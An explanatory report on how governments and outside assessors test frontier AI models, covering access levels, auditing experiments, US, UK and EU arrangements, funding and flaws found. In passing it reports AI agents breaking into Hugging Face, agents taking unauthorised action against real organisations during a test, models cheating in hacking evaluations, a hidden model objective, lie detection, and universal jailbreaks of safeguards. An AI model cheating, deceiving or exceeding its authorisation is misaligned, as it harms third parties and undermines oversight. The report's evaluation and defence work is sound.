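Visible reasoning helps a tester tell whether a model that failed a task couldn't do it or chose not to. Logs of longer tasks show how the model reached its answer, including whether it cheated. The developer can also supply the probability the model gave to each word it might have written, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts a tester needs. If a model that answers without reasoning first gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who only reads answers needs about 30,000 attempts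 for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester with the probabilities can calculate that rate from one run by multiplying together the probabilities of the words in the answer, but only for wording the tester has already thought of.

Testers who are allowed to retrain the model on their own examples can estimate the upper limit of its abilities more reliably, because a model that has learned not to answer questions about a pathogen may answer them after such training. This access matters most when customers can also retrain the model or when someone might steal it, because an attacker could then retrain it in the same way.

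Testers with access to the weights (the trained parameters) can read the model's internal state while it answers, and alter parts of that state to see whether a hidden behaviour appears. The developer can give this access without handing over the file, by letting testers run their tools on its servers or in its offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an earlier experiment in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only the ordinary interface did not.

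Testers can learn things from a company's documents and staff that they can't learn by prompting the model, such as what the training data contained and which test results the company left out. Companies disclose very different amounts. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could have checked how OpenAI got those results if it had also received the transcripts of the internal tests.

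Access to documents and staff is a poor substitute for access to the model, though. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that it covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

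Time limits matter at every level. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they mostly find the obvious weaknesses. They also concede that a model may change during 20 days of testing, so that the version tested isn't the one that goes on sale. Executive Order 14409 allows US agencies up to 30 days, or about 21 business days, which is close to the EU code's minimum.

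### How much difference access makes

Most arguments for deeper access rest on what a tester could do in principle, but Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of access. They built automated auditors, small neural networks trained to do one auditing job, and varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times.

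A neural network passes an input through a series of layers to produce an answer. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the answer. At the next level, the auditor also saw the scores or probabilities behind the answer. Higher levels added the numbers inside the layers, starting with the layer closest to the output.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Deeper access reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's answers, and more queries provide more answers.

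Another of the auditor's tasks was to catch a cheating developer. The auditor sent a query to one of 1,500 small classifiers, and the developer sometimes returned the classifier's response to a different input. The researchers scored the auditor by how often it would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the answers scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Seeing more helped because all the layers that lead to a yes or no are harder to fake than the answer itself. On average, adding the raw score behind each answer raised the result by 0.08, the layer closest to the output added 0.06, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05.

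The third job, detecting lies, used real language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. On the same kind of score, access to the layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 transcripts and that one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to any layer. An auditor with both that layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

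These results suggest that a company unwilling to open up its whole model could compromise by showing auditors one layer or, for some jobs, by allowing more queries instead. But the access auditors need depends on the model as well as the job. Auditors that saw only the text of replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on Gemma would give auditors of Mistral far too little information.

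The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, where a model under pressure changed its usual answer, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More access sometimes made detection worse, probably because the detector learned details specific to its training lies. This is a serious limitation because an auditor looking for deception in a frontier model won't know in advance what kind to expect.

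The study used tiny classifiers with five inputs each and didn't test retraining, documents or interviews. A better auditing method might also get more information from the same access. Still, the study is a good reason to ask what an auditor wants to find out before deciding how much the auditor should see.

Computing budgets also affect results. AISI, the British institute, found that raising the cap on an AI agent's computing changes its measured capability, including the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A tester with excellent access but a small computing budget may therefore underestimate a model.

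### Theft and leaks

Developers have a good reason to resist deeper access, because each level can help someone steal or misuse the model. Someone who analyses a model's word probabilities can work out details of its architecture. With access to its internal activity, they may be able to reconstruct some of its parameters. A dishonest tester could use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests to plan a cyberattack.

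Government testers can also cause harm by accident. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's hacking safeguards. Investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some external hacking evaluations.

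However, model theft is already a danger without outside testers. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A tester who works through the developer's servers adds little to that danger, because the weights stay with the developer.

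Charnock and colleagues therefore favour structured access, in which testers use approved tools through a controlled interface and never hold the weights. They suggest borrowing ordinary precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file a tester opens, document rooms on company premises and confidentiality agreements. These precautions seem adequate for most of the levels, and banks already take similar ones with their auditors.

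More ambitious proposals would use technology so that neither side has to trust the other. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. A developer could load a model into one, NIST could load its hidden questions, and only the scores would come out. That would solve the problem that stops AITE from testing closed models on their developers' servers. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let a company prove that a score came from a particular model without revealing the model. But these tools are still too inefficient for testers to rely on them for very large models, and enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

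Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the risks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This argument is weak because volunteering shows only that companies think the access they chose to give was worthwhile. They might feel very differently about a level of access they have so far refused.

### Who gets what

The table below covers closed models, since anyone can download an open-weight one. It shows the access that testers or developers have disclosed, except for the EU AI Office, where it shows what the law appears to allow. "Not public" means the current terms are undisclosed, so a tester may have more access than the table suggests.

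| Level of access | Developer | Outside assessor | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards reduced | Yes | Some assessors | Frequently | Yes, for some models | Can request |
| Reasoning and logs | Yes | Some assessors | Not public | Some classifier data in 2025; current terms not public | Can request |
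| Permission to retrain | Yes | Seldom | Not public | Not public | Can probably request |
| Weights | Yes | Not public | Not public | Not public | Can probably request |
| Documents and staff | Yes | Embedded assessors, within an agreed scope | Not public | Some security information in 2025; current terms not public | Can demand documents |

The public knows more about what METR and Transluce are allowed to see than about what governments are allowed to see. Some of this secrecy protects safeguards, but disclosing that a government had permission to retrain a model would not help attackers.

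### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already renegotiated theirs. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson saying those two partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, usually records the parties' intentions without legally binding them.

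The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. The later tests are useful because a developer may change a model or its safeguards once customers have it. The agreements also provide for classified testing, and NIST notes that developers frequently reduce a model's safeguards for CAISI.

Access under the agreements is voluntary, and CAISI can't compel a company to fix what the testers find. The announcement's phrase "voluntary product improvements" is accurate. A developer could ignore a result it disliked and release the model anyway, although displeasing the government had become riskier for AI companies by the summer.

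### The request to let US agencies go first

UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, and it lost some in September 2026. It had been getting unusually early and deep access to Anthropic's models. According to Ticong, Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations, internal security information and classifier data. In 2026 AISI tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. It was also allowed to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had otherwise restricted to selected US organisations.

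Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). AISI could still use the public version, Fable 5.1, but its stricter safeguards would make the model's abilities harder to measure. AISI also lost the chance to report findings before launch, when Anthropic could most easily have changed the safeguards in response.

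On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

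Anthropic appeared to comply, saying it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access to Mythos 5.1 as quickly as possible. OpenAI declined to comment, so its response is less clear. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) records that OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra with the model's hacking classifiers off before its release on September 3.

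The security argument for the US testing first has some merit. If a model can find flaws in American power companies' software, British testers could use it to find them too, and a leak from Britain could expose those flaws before anyone had fixed them. But AISI is a close partner that had tested earlier models, and the two governments could have tested at the same time. The White House request may also not be the only reason AISI didn't test Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had recently paused some external hacking evaluations after the incident at AISI.

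On October 11, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction. Reuters reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. Butcher writes that the reversal restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

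AISI has since had at least some of the access it wants. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026, reports tests of both models with their hacking safeguards disabled. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the publication date alone doesn't prove that AISI had the model before the public did.

AISI's voluntary access therefore depends on the consent of both the developer and the developer's government. AISI's budget was much larger than CAISSI's, but that did not entitle AISI to access Mythos 5.1.

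### The EU's power to demand access

The EU has a legal power that the British and American institutes lack. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the documents the office has collected aren't enough. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

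To run an evaluation, the Commission can request access to a model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and set a deadline. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and there seems to be no public example yet of the Commission using them to demand access to a model.

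The law doesn't settle how much access testers can get. It mentions source code, the software that trains or runs a model, but not weights. A tester could reasonably call weights a technical means. A developer might argue that an interface with the safeguards off is "appropriate" and that permission to retrain the model isn't. A court might then have to decide between the Commission and the company.

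The code of practice has a similar gap. Developers that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as three levels of access. "Best practice" means asking the model questions and reading its answers, with minimal information about the model. "The state of the art" adds some retraining and limited views of the model's internals, and the innovative option means full access to the internals with comprehensive information. They would use the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for models with a large jump in ability. Their proposal would help, but it isn't binding.

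The bigger limitation is that the AI Office may be able to demand access to a model only once it is on the European market. The Act's duties mainly apply to models that have reached that market, so Article 92 doesn't clearly cover a model that a developer uses only internally in San Francisco. CAISI and AISI can see some models months before release, but only if the developer invites them.

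## Which models and risks get tested, and how fast

Even a tester with full access has to choose which models to examine and what to look for. Governments mostly test models from a few large companies for hacking and weapons abilities. Many other models, and several other kinds of harm, are tested only by developers or not at all.

### Who tests for what

Testers focus most on hacking. The NSA's classified benchmark covers only hacking, and CAISSI also tests for it, as do large developers before major releases. UK AISI tests models on simulated attacks on company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

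Testing covers biological and chemical weapons fairly well. CAISSI leads the unclassified American work, AISI has its own researchers in both fields, and developers hire specialists such as SecureBio. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, its first through a partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry.

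Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't easily stop it. American officials have published little about testing for this, and the TRAINS Taskforce's stated remit doesn't include it. The British do much more, and in 2026 AISI published work on whether models would sabotage AI safety research and whether they can break out of the isolated machines testers run them on. METR and Apollo Research also concentrate on this risk, but only where a developer gives them access.

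The testers mostly do not cover bias and privacy. AISI gives seven examples of its research areas, and neither is among them. When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. The American centre turned towards national security and foreign AI in June 2025.

Many testers check everyday reliability, meaning whether a model answers ordinary questions correctly, but each covers a small part of it. NIST's AITE has three narrow tests, Europe's sector facilities examine individual products, and AISI has studied whether chatbots misinform voters. None routinely checks whether the leading models give sound advice about tax or medicine.

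| Risk | US government | UK AISI | Developers | Outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | NSA, CAISSI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical misuse | CAISSI with other agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Little public evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, by invitation |
| Bias and privacy | A pilot in 2024 | Not a listed research area | Some tests | Occasional |
| Everyday reliability | Three narrow AITE tests | Occasional studies | Yes | Mostly tests of single products |

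There is a reasonable case for these priorities, though it doesn't extend to bias. A biological attack could kill many people who never used the model, while customers notice unreliable answers and can switch to a competitor. But a job applicant whom a model unfairly marks down will probably never find out, and neither will the employer who bought the software. Customers therefore put little pressure on developers to fix bias, and governments do little to look for it.

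### What the US framework leaves out

The White House's August 2026 framework covers closed models that exceed the classified threshold, and developers submit them shortly before release. It therefore leaves out open-weight models, less capable models, and models that companies keep for their own use.

According to Axios, the framework explicitly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The administration hasn't published its reasons, but people close to the discussions have suggested some. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that the framework was a way to cooperate before release and "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. A source quoted in the same article said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in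 the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

Another possible reason is that open models are less dangerous for now. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that these models don't yet match the top American systems. It also describes the administration as wanting to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the US loses the race with China.

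The main objection is that the framework provides testing before release only for closed models, even though nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, Anthropic could shut the model off because it ran on servers Anthropic controlled. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, people all over the world would have kept their copies, and some would have retrained them to stop refusing harmful requests. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

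Open models are also close behind. AISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the change in US policy. If the newer gap applied to Mythos, open models would catch up with it between August and November. It might take longer, since Mythos was an unusually large advance, but the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight systems.

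The exemption doesn't stop governments from testing open models after release. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking, and CAISI has also evaluated DeepSeek's models. But the exemption removes the head start that would let a hospital or power company fix its systems before a model is released. An American framework could get that head start from an American company about to publish an open model, but not from an unwilling Chinese company, so the exemption is much harder to defend for American companies.

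Supporters of the exemption could reply that a review would discourage American companies from publishing open models, leaving the market to China. Some critics think the exemption itself helps Chinese companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The administration has considered other ways to deal with Chinese models, including making American firms that host them guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. In August it hadn't settled on one.

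Developers can also try to make an open model safer before release by removing dangerous material from its training data. AISI tested this on open-weight models of proteins and found that it worked, but that further training might undo it.

Leaving out less capable models makes more sense, because it saves testers time and spares small firms a delay, but it is hard to know which models those are. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A model could fall below the threshold in a low-budget test, then exceed it when a well-funded criminal runs it for longer. The threshold also covers only hacking, so it could exclude even the world's best model at designing toxins. CAISSI might test that model anyway, but only if its developer had agreed.

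The framework does not cover models that a company uses only internally, because the 30-day review comes before a release to trusted partners and never begins if the developer plans no release. Internal models can still do damage, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Unless a developer volunteers such a model, the main outside checks on it are embedded assessors and the risk summaries that California requires.

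### The public exercise of 2024

In September and October 2024, NIST ran an online red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations, in which members of the public tested three general-purpose language models for bias, privacy leaks and false information. Any adult living in the United States could join, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled.

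The tasks were deliberately mild. Participants tried to make one application reveal the endings of television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They also tried to make a meal planner ignore people's diets, to represent harmful bias, and a travel assistant state falsehoods with confidence. NIST (2025) counted it as a failure if an application gave out something it should have withheld or withheld something it should have provided.

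NIST's published results also cover ordinary use and fixed prompts, so they don't show how often attackers succeeded. In one set of judgments, annotators found a violation in 185 cases, found none in 445, and couldn't tell in 111. In a smaller set, which NIST calls calibrated, they found a violation in 49 cases and none in 218, a rate of 18%. If annotators often can't tell whether a chatbot has spoiled a television series or broken the rules of a diet, they will find it even harder to judge whether it has treated someone unfairly.

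A second exercise followed at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, on October 24–26. Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers picked testers from the 30 best performers in the online exercise and split them into two teams. The teams tried to produce failures in six categories of risk, using systems submitted by four companies. They also judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red-teaming.

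WIRED reports who the government partner was and how many failures the teams found, both of which Kennedy and colleagues omit. According to The Decoder's summary of WIRED's account, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the exercise was part of a NIST programme and involved about 40 researchers. They tested Meta's Llama language model, Anote's platform for building AI models, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Over two days, they found 139 new ways around the safeguards, some of which made systems reveal personal data or help with cyberattacks. They also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

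Without the number of attempts or the seriousness of each failure, a count of 139 is weak evidence of how unsafe the systems were. A more informative finding is that Llama would explain how to join terrorist groups if the testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. A red team that worked only in English would have missed this. The finding supports Kennedy and colleagues' main argument, that companies' own red teams are often too alike and rely too much on the company's idea of what counts as harm. Humane Intelligence ran a similar exercise with Singapore's government in late 2024, covering nine countries and languages.

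The participants wrote a report on the CAMLIS exercise, but NIST never published it. One of them confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and noted the timing, January 2025, when Trump returned to office. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the new administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had been very difficult even under Biden. One anonymous participant suspected political hostility to diversity work. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

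The evidence about motive comes from anonymous sources, and some facts partly conflict with it. Trump's action plan of July 2025 called for this kind of red-teaming, and NIST published the results of the online exercise that November. However, that publication identifies the applications only as A, B and C, and its tasks were about recipes and television, so it was probably easier to release than a list of ways to make named companies' products help terrorists.

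### Staff and money

CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress and has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. Its total for the 2026 fiscal year is about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. AISI has £66 million a year, or about $88 million. Some reports say that AISI has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and others say eight times, because only the first figure counts the loan.

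AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Star reports that AISI has roughly 100 staff, so CAISI probably has around 30. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

The number of completed tests is harder to compare. CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by May 2026. AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of Beaumont (2025), *Our 2025 year in review*. One system may need several evaluations, so these figures don't show that CAISI did more testing.

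Developers don't publish comparable figures for their testing staff, but they clearly have more money. Anthropic's expected spending on its work with Accenture alone averages at least $200 million a year, about 13 times CAISSI's funding. New PhDs who join AI companies often get twice the maximum pay for most federal employees, and senior researchers get five times or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Britain's AISI also pays less than developers but still recruits. Its pay goes up to £145,000, except for senior leaders, and The Star reports that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages.

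The American centre is also part of NIST, which lost staff in 2025. That February, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, some of them at the AI institute. It dismissed about 70 in March. Even a small number of such dismissals can hurt an AI office, because probationary employees are mostly recent hires, and so are most of the government's AI specialists. In May the White House proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million.

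Both parties have since shown interest in expanding the centre. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would authorise $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. A draft of a broader bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had suggested $100 million. The president's 2027 budget requests $27 million, partly for faster tests of frontier models and more evaluations of Chinese ones.

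IFP estimated the centre's needs by pricing the tasks in Trump's action plan. For $26 million a year, the centre could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. Doing everything in the plan would take $84 million, including $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and following AI progress. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so an extra $10 million would pay for about 28 people. That would roughly double the staff but still leave the centre much smaller than AISI.

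The Federation of American Scientists proposes a new national laboratory that would work for the Commerce Department but not be bound by federal pay rules. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Its example of a large one is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent laboratories of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in AI. Expanding CAISI could be faster, particularly if NIST moved money from its other work. IFP says about 70% of NIST's main research account of around $1.1 billion is flexible.

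### The queue

The average number of reviews a programme would have open at once equals the number of models that arrive per day multiplied by the number of days each review takes.

If a developer releases four models in seven weeks and the government spends 30 days reviewing each, an average of about 2.4 reviews will be open at any time (4 models ÷ 49 days × 30 days). With five developers releasing at the same pace, about 12 would be open. This pace is fast but realistic, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in less than three weeks in September 2026.

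If the testers could handle only five reviews at once, they would finish about eight in seven weeks while 20 new models arrived. The backlog would grow by about 12 models every seven weeks. Under a voluntary scheme with a 30-day limit, developers wouldn't wait, so officials would have to skip some models or test them less thoroughly.

The few reviews with public dates took less than 30 days. OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, and the Center for American Progress notes that news of the government's approval for a broad launch came 12 days later, on July 8. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. If each review took 12 days, the five developers would have about five reviews open at once. But in both cases the testers may have had the model before it was released or announced, and the reviews may have been quick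 because they were shallow.

Automation would help only modestly. Suppose running tests takes 10 of the 30 days and experts spend the other 20 studying the results. Running the tests twice as fast would save five days, reducing the number of open reviews from 12 to 10. AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, and another that helps people follow what an AI agent did during a long task. The second may save more time, because reading is slow. IFP says that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check how it reached an answer. They can't safely rely on the score alone, because AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

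Reserving full reviews for the riskiest models would save much more time. If a quarter of the models got a full 30-day review and the rest got a five-day check, the average would be about 11 days, and five developers would have between four and five reviews open. But testers would be identifying the risky models with quick tests, which can understate what a model can do. They could reduce that danger by also using facts that don't require testing, such as how much computing went into training and whether the model is a smaller version of one they have already reviewed. They should also give high priority to models whose weights the developer plans to publish, since a mistake about an open model is permanent.

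## Whether government testers find what companies miss

Government testers' results can be compared with the developer's own in only a handful of public cases, and in several of those the developer decided what to publish. Still, the testers in these cases found serious flaws that the companies had missed, at least one of them in a product already on sale.

### Flaws that developers fixed in 2025

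ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that browses websites and uses software on a customer's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that they found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used these flaws to take control of the computers the agent was using and pose as the customer on websites where the customer had logged in.

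CAISI initially thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections. Its team then combined the flaws with a weakness in the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

OpenAI tested the product itself before releasing it but missed the two flaws that CAISI found. A conventional security tester might have dismissed them, as CAISI nearly did, and an AI specialist might never have looked for them. CAISI had both kinds of expert on one team.

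UK AISI spent longer testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, the company's internal rules, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also stopped banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds of attack.

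AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed some product settings, corrected the way it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers. Some of the flaws had let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards came to more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, so AISI was finding flaws in a system that had already been examined.

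Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, and let them test the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers could see the score a classifier gave each attempt and practise on an unprotected model before moving on to better defended ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found several ways past the filters, including a universal jailbreak, which works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic decided that a patch would not stop similar attacks, so it redesigned the safeguards.

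Anthropic gave no number of flaws or hours. AISI later put the total from its biosecurity work with the two companies at "dozens".

Real attackers don't get as much help as AISI did, and OpenAI points out that some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without it, which makes the findings somewhat less alarming. But OpenAI's own staff presumably had at least as much access as AISI, so access can't explain why they hadn't already found the same flaws. More likely, AISI's testers tried different things.

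### How long safeguards hold out

A tester with enough time can usually find another flaw, so a list of flaws doesn't show whether safeguards are improving. AISI therefore also measures how long its experts need to break through them.

The latest public figures come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and some companies' models were much better protected than others'.

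The 40-fold improvement started from a very low base. If an expert needed ten minutes to break the older model, breaking the newer one would take six hours and 40 minutes, which is less than a working day.

Besides needing time, an attacker risks being banned. By the end of AISI's work with OpenAI, anyone looking for a universal jailbreak would have set off many warnings. AISI's testers could ignore the warnings because OpenAI had switched off the bans, but a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

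However, attackers may not need to spend those hours themselves. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. If a program can do the searching, expert hours become a less useful measure, and the cost of computing and the number of warnings matter more. The December figures are also a year old, and developers have since replaced most of the models and safeguards.

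### A second opinion on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched a project worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. A government tester could help by checking whether the model was as dangerous as the company claimed.

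AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The other kind was a simulated attack on a whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from that failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching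 the industrial part.

In May, AISI tested a newer version. According to AISI results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), it succeeded in six of ten attempts on the company network and three of ten on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes and about 26% to 88% for six, so the improvement on the company network could be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

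These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a real advance, but not the most alarming interpretation of that claim. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The practice networks had no staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. However, the scores may also be too low, because the model was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit.

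AISI didn't find a danger here that Anthropic had overlooked, but it gave outsiders a reason to believe the company. It could also compare the model with its records of hacking ability, which cover several companies' models since 2023. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November. It found that Mythos Preview was well above both trends. Anthropic could have compared the model with its own earlier ones, but readers would have had to trust the company selling the product.

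### How far behind DeepSeek is

CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro lower than DeepSeek did. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and found it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the leading American models.

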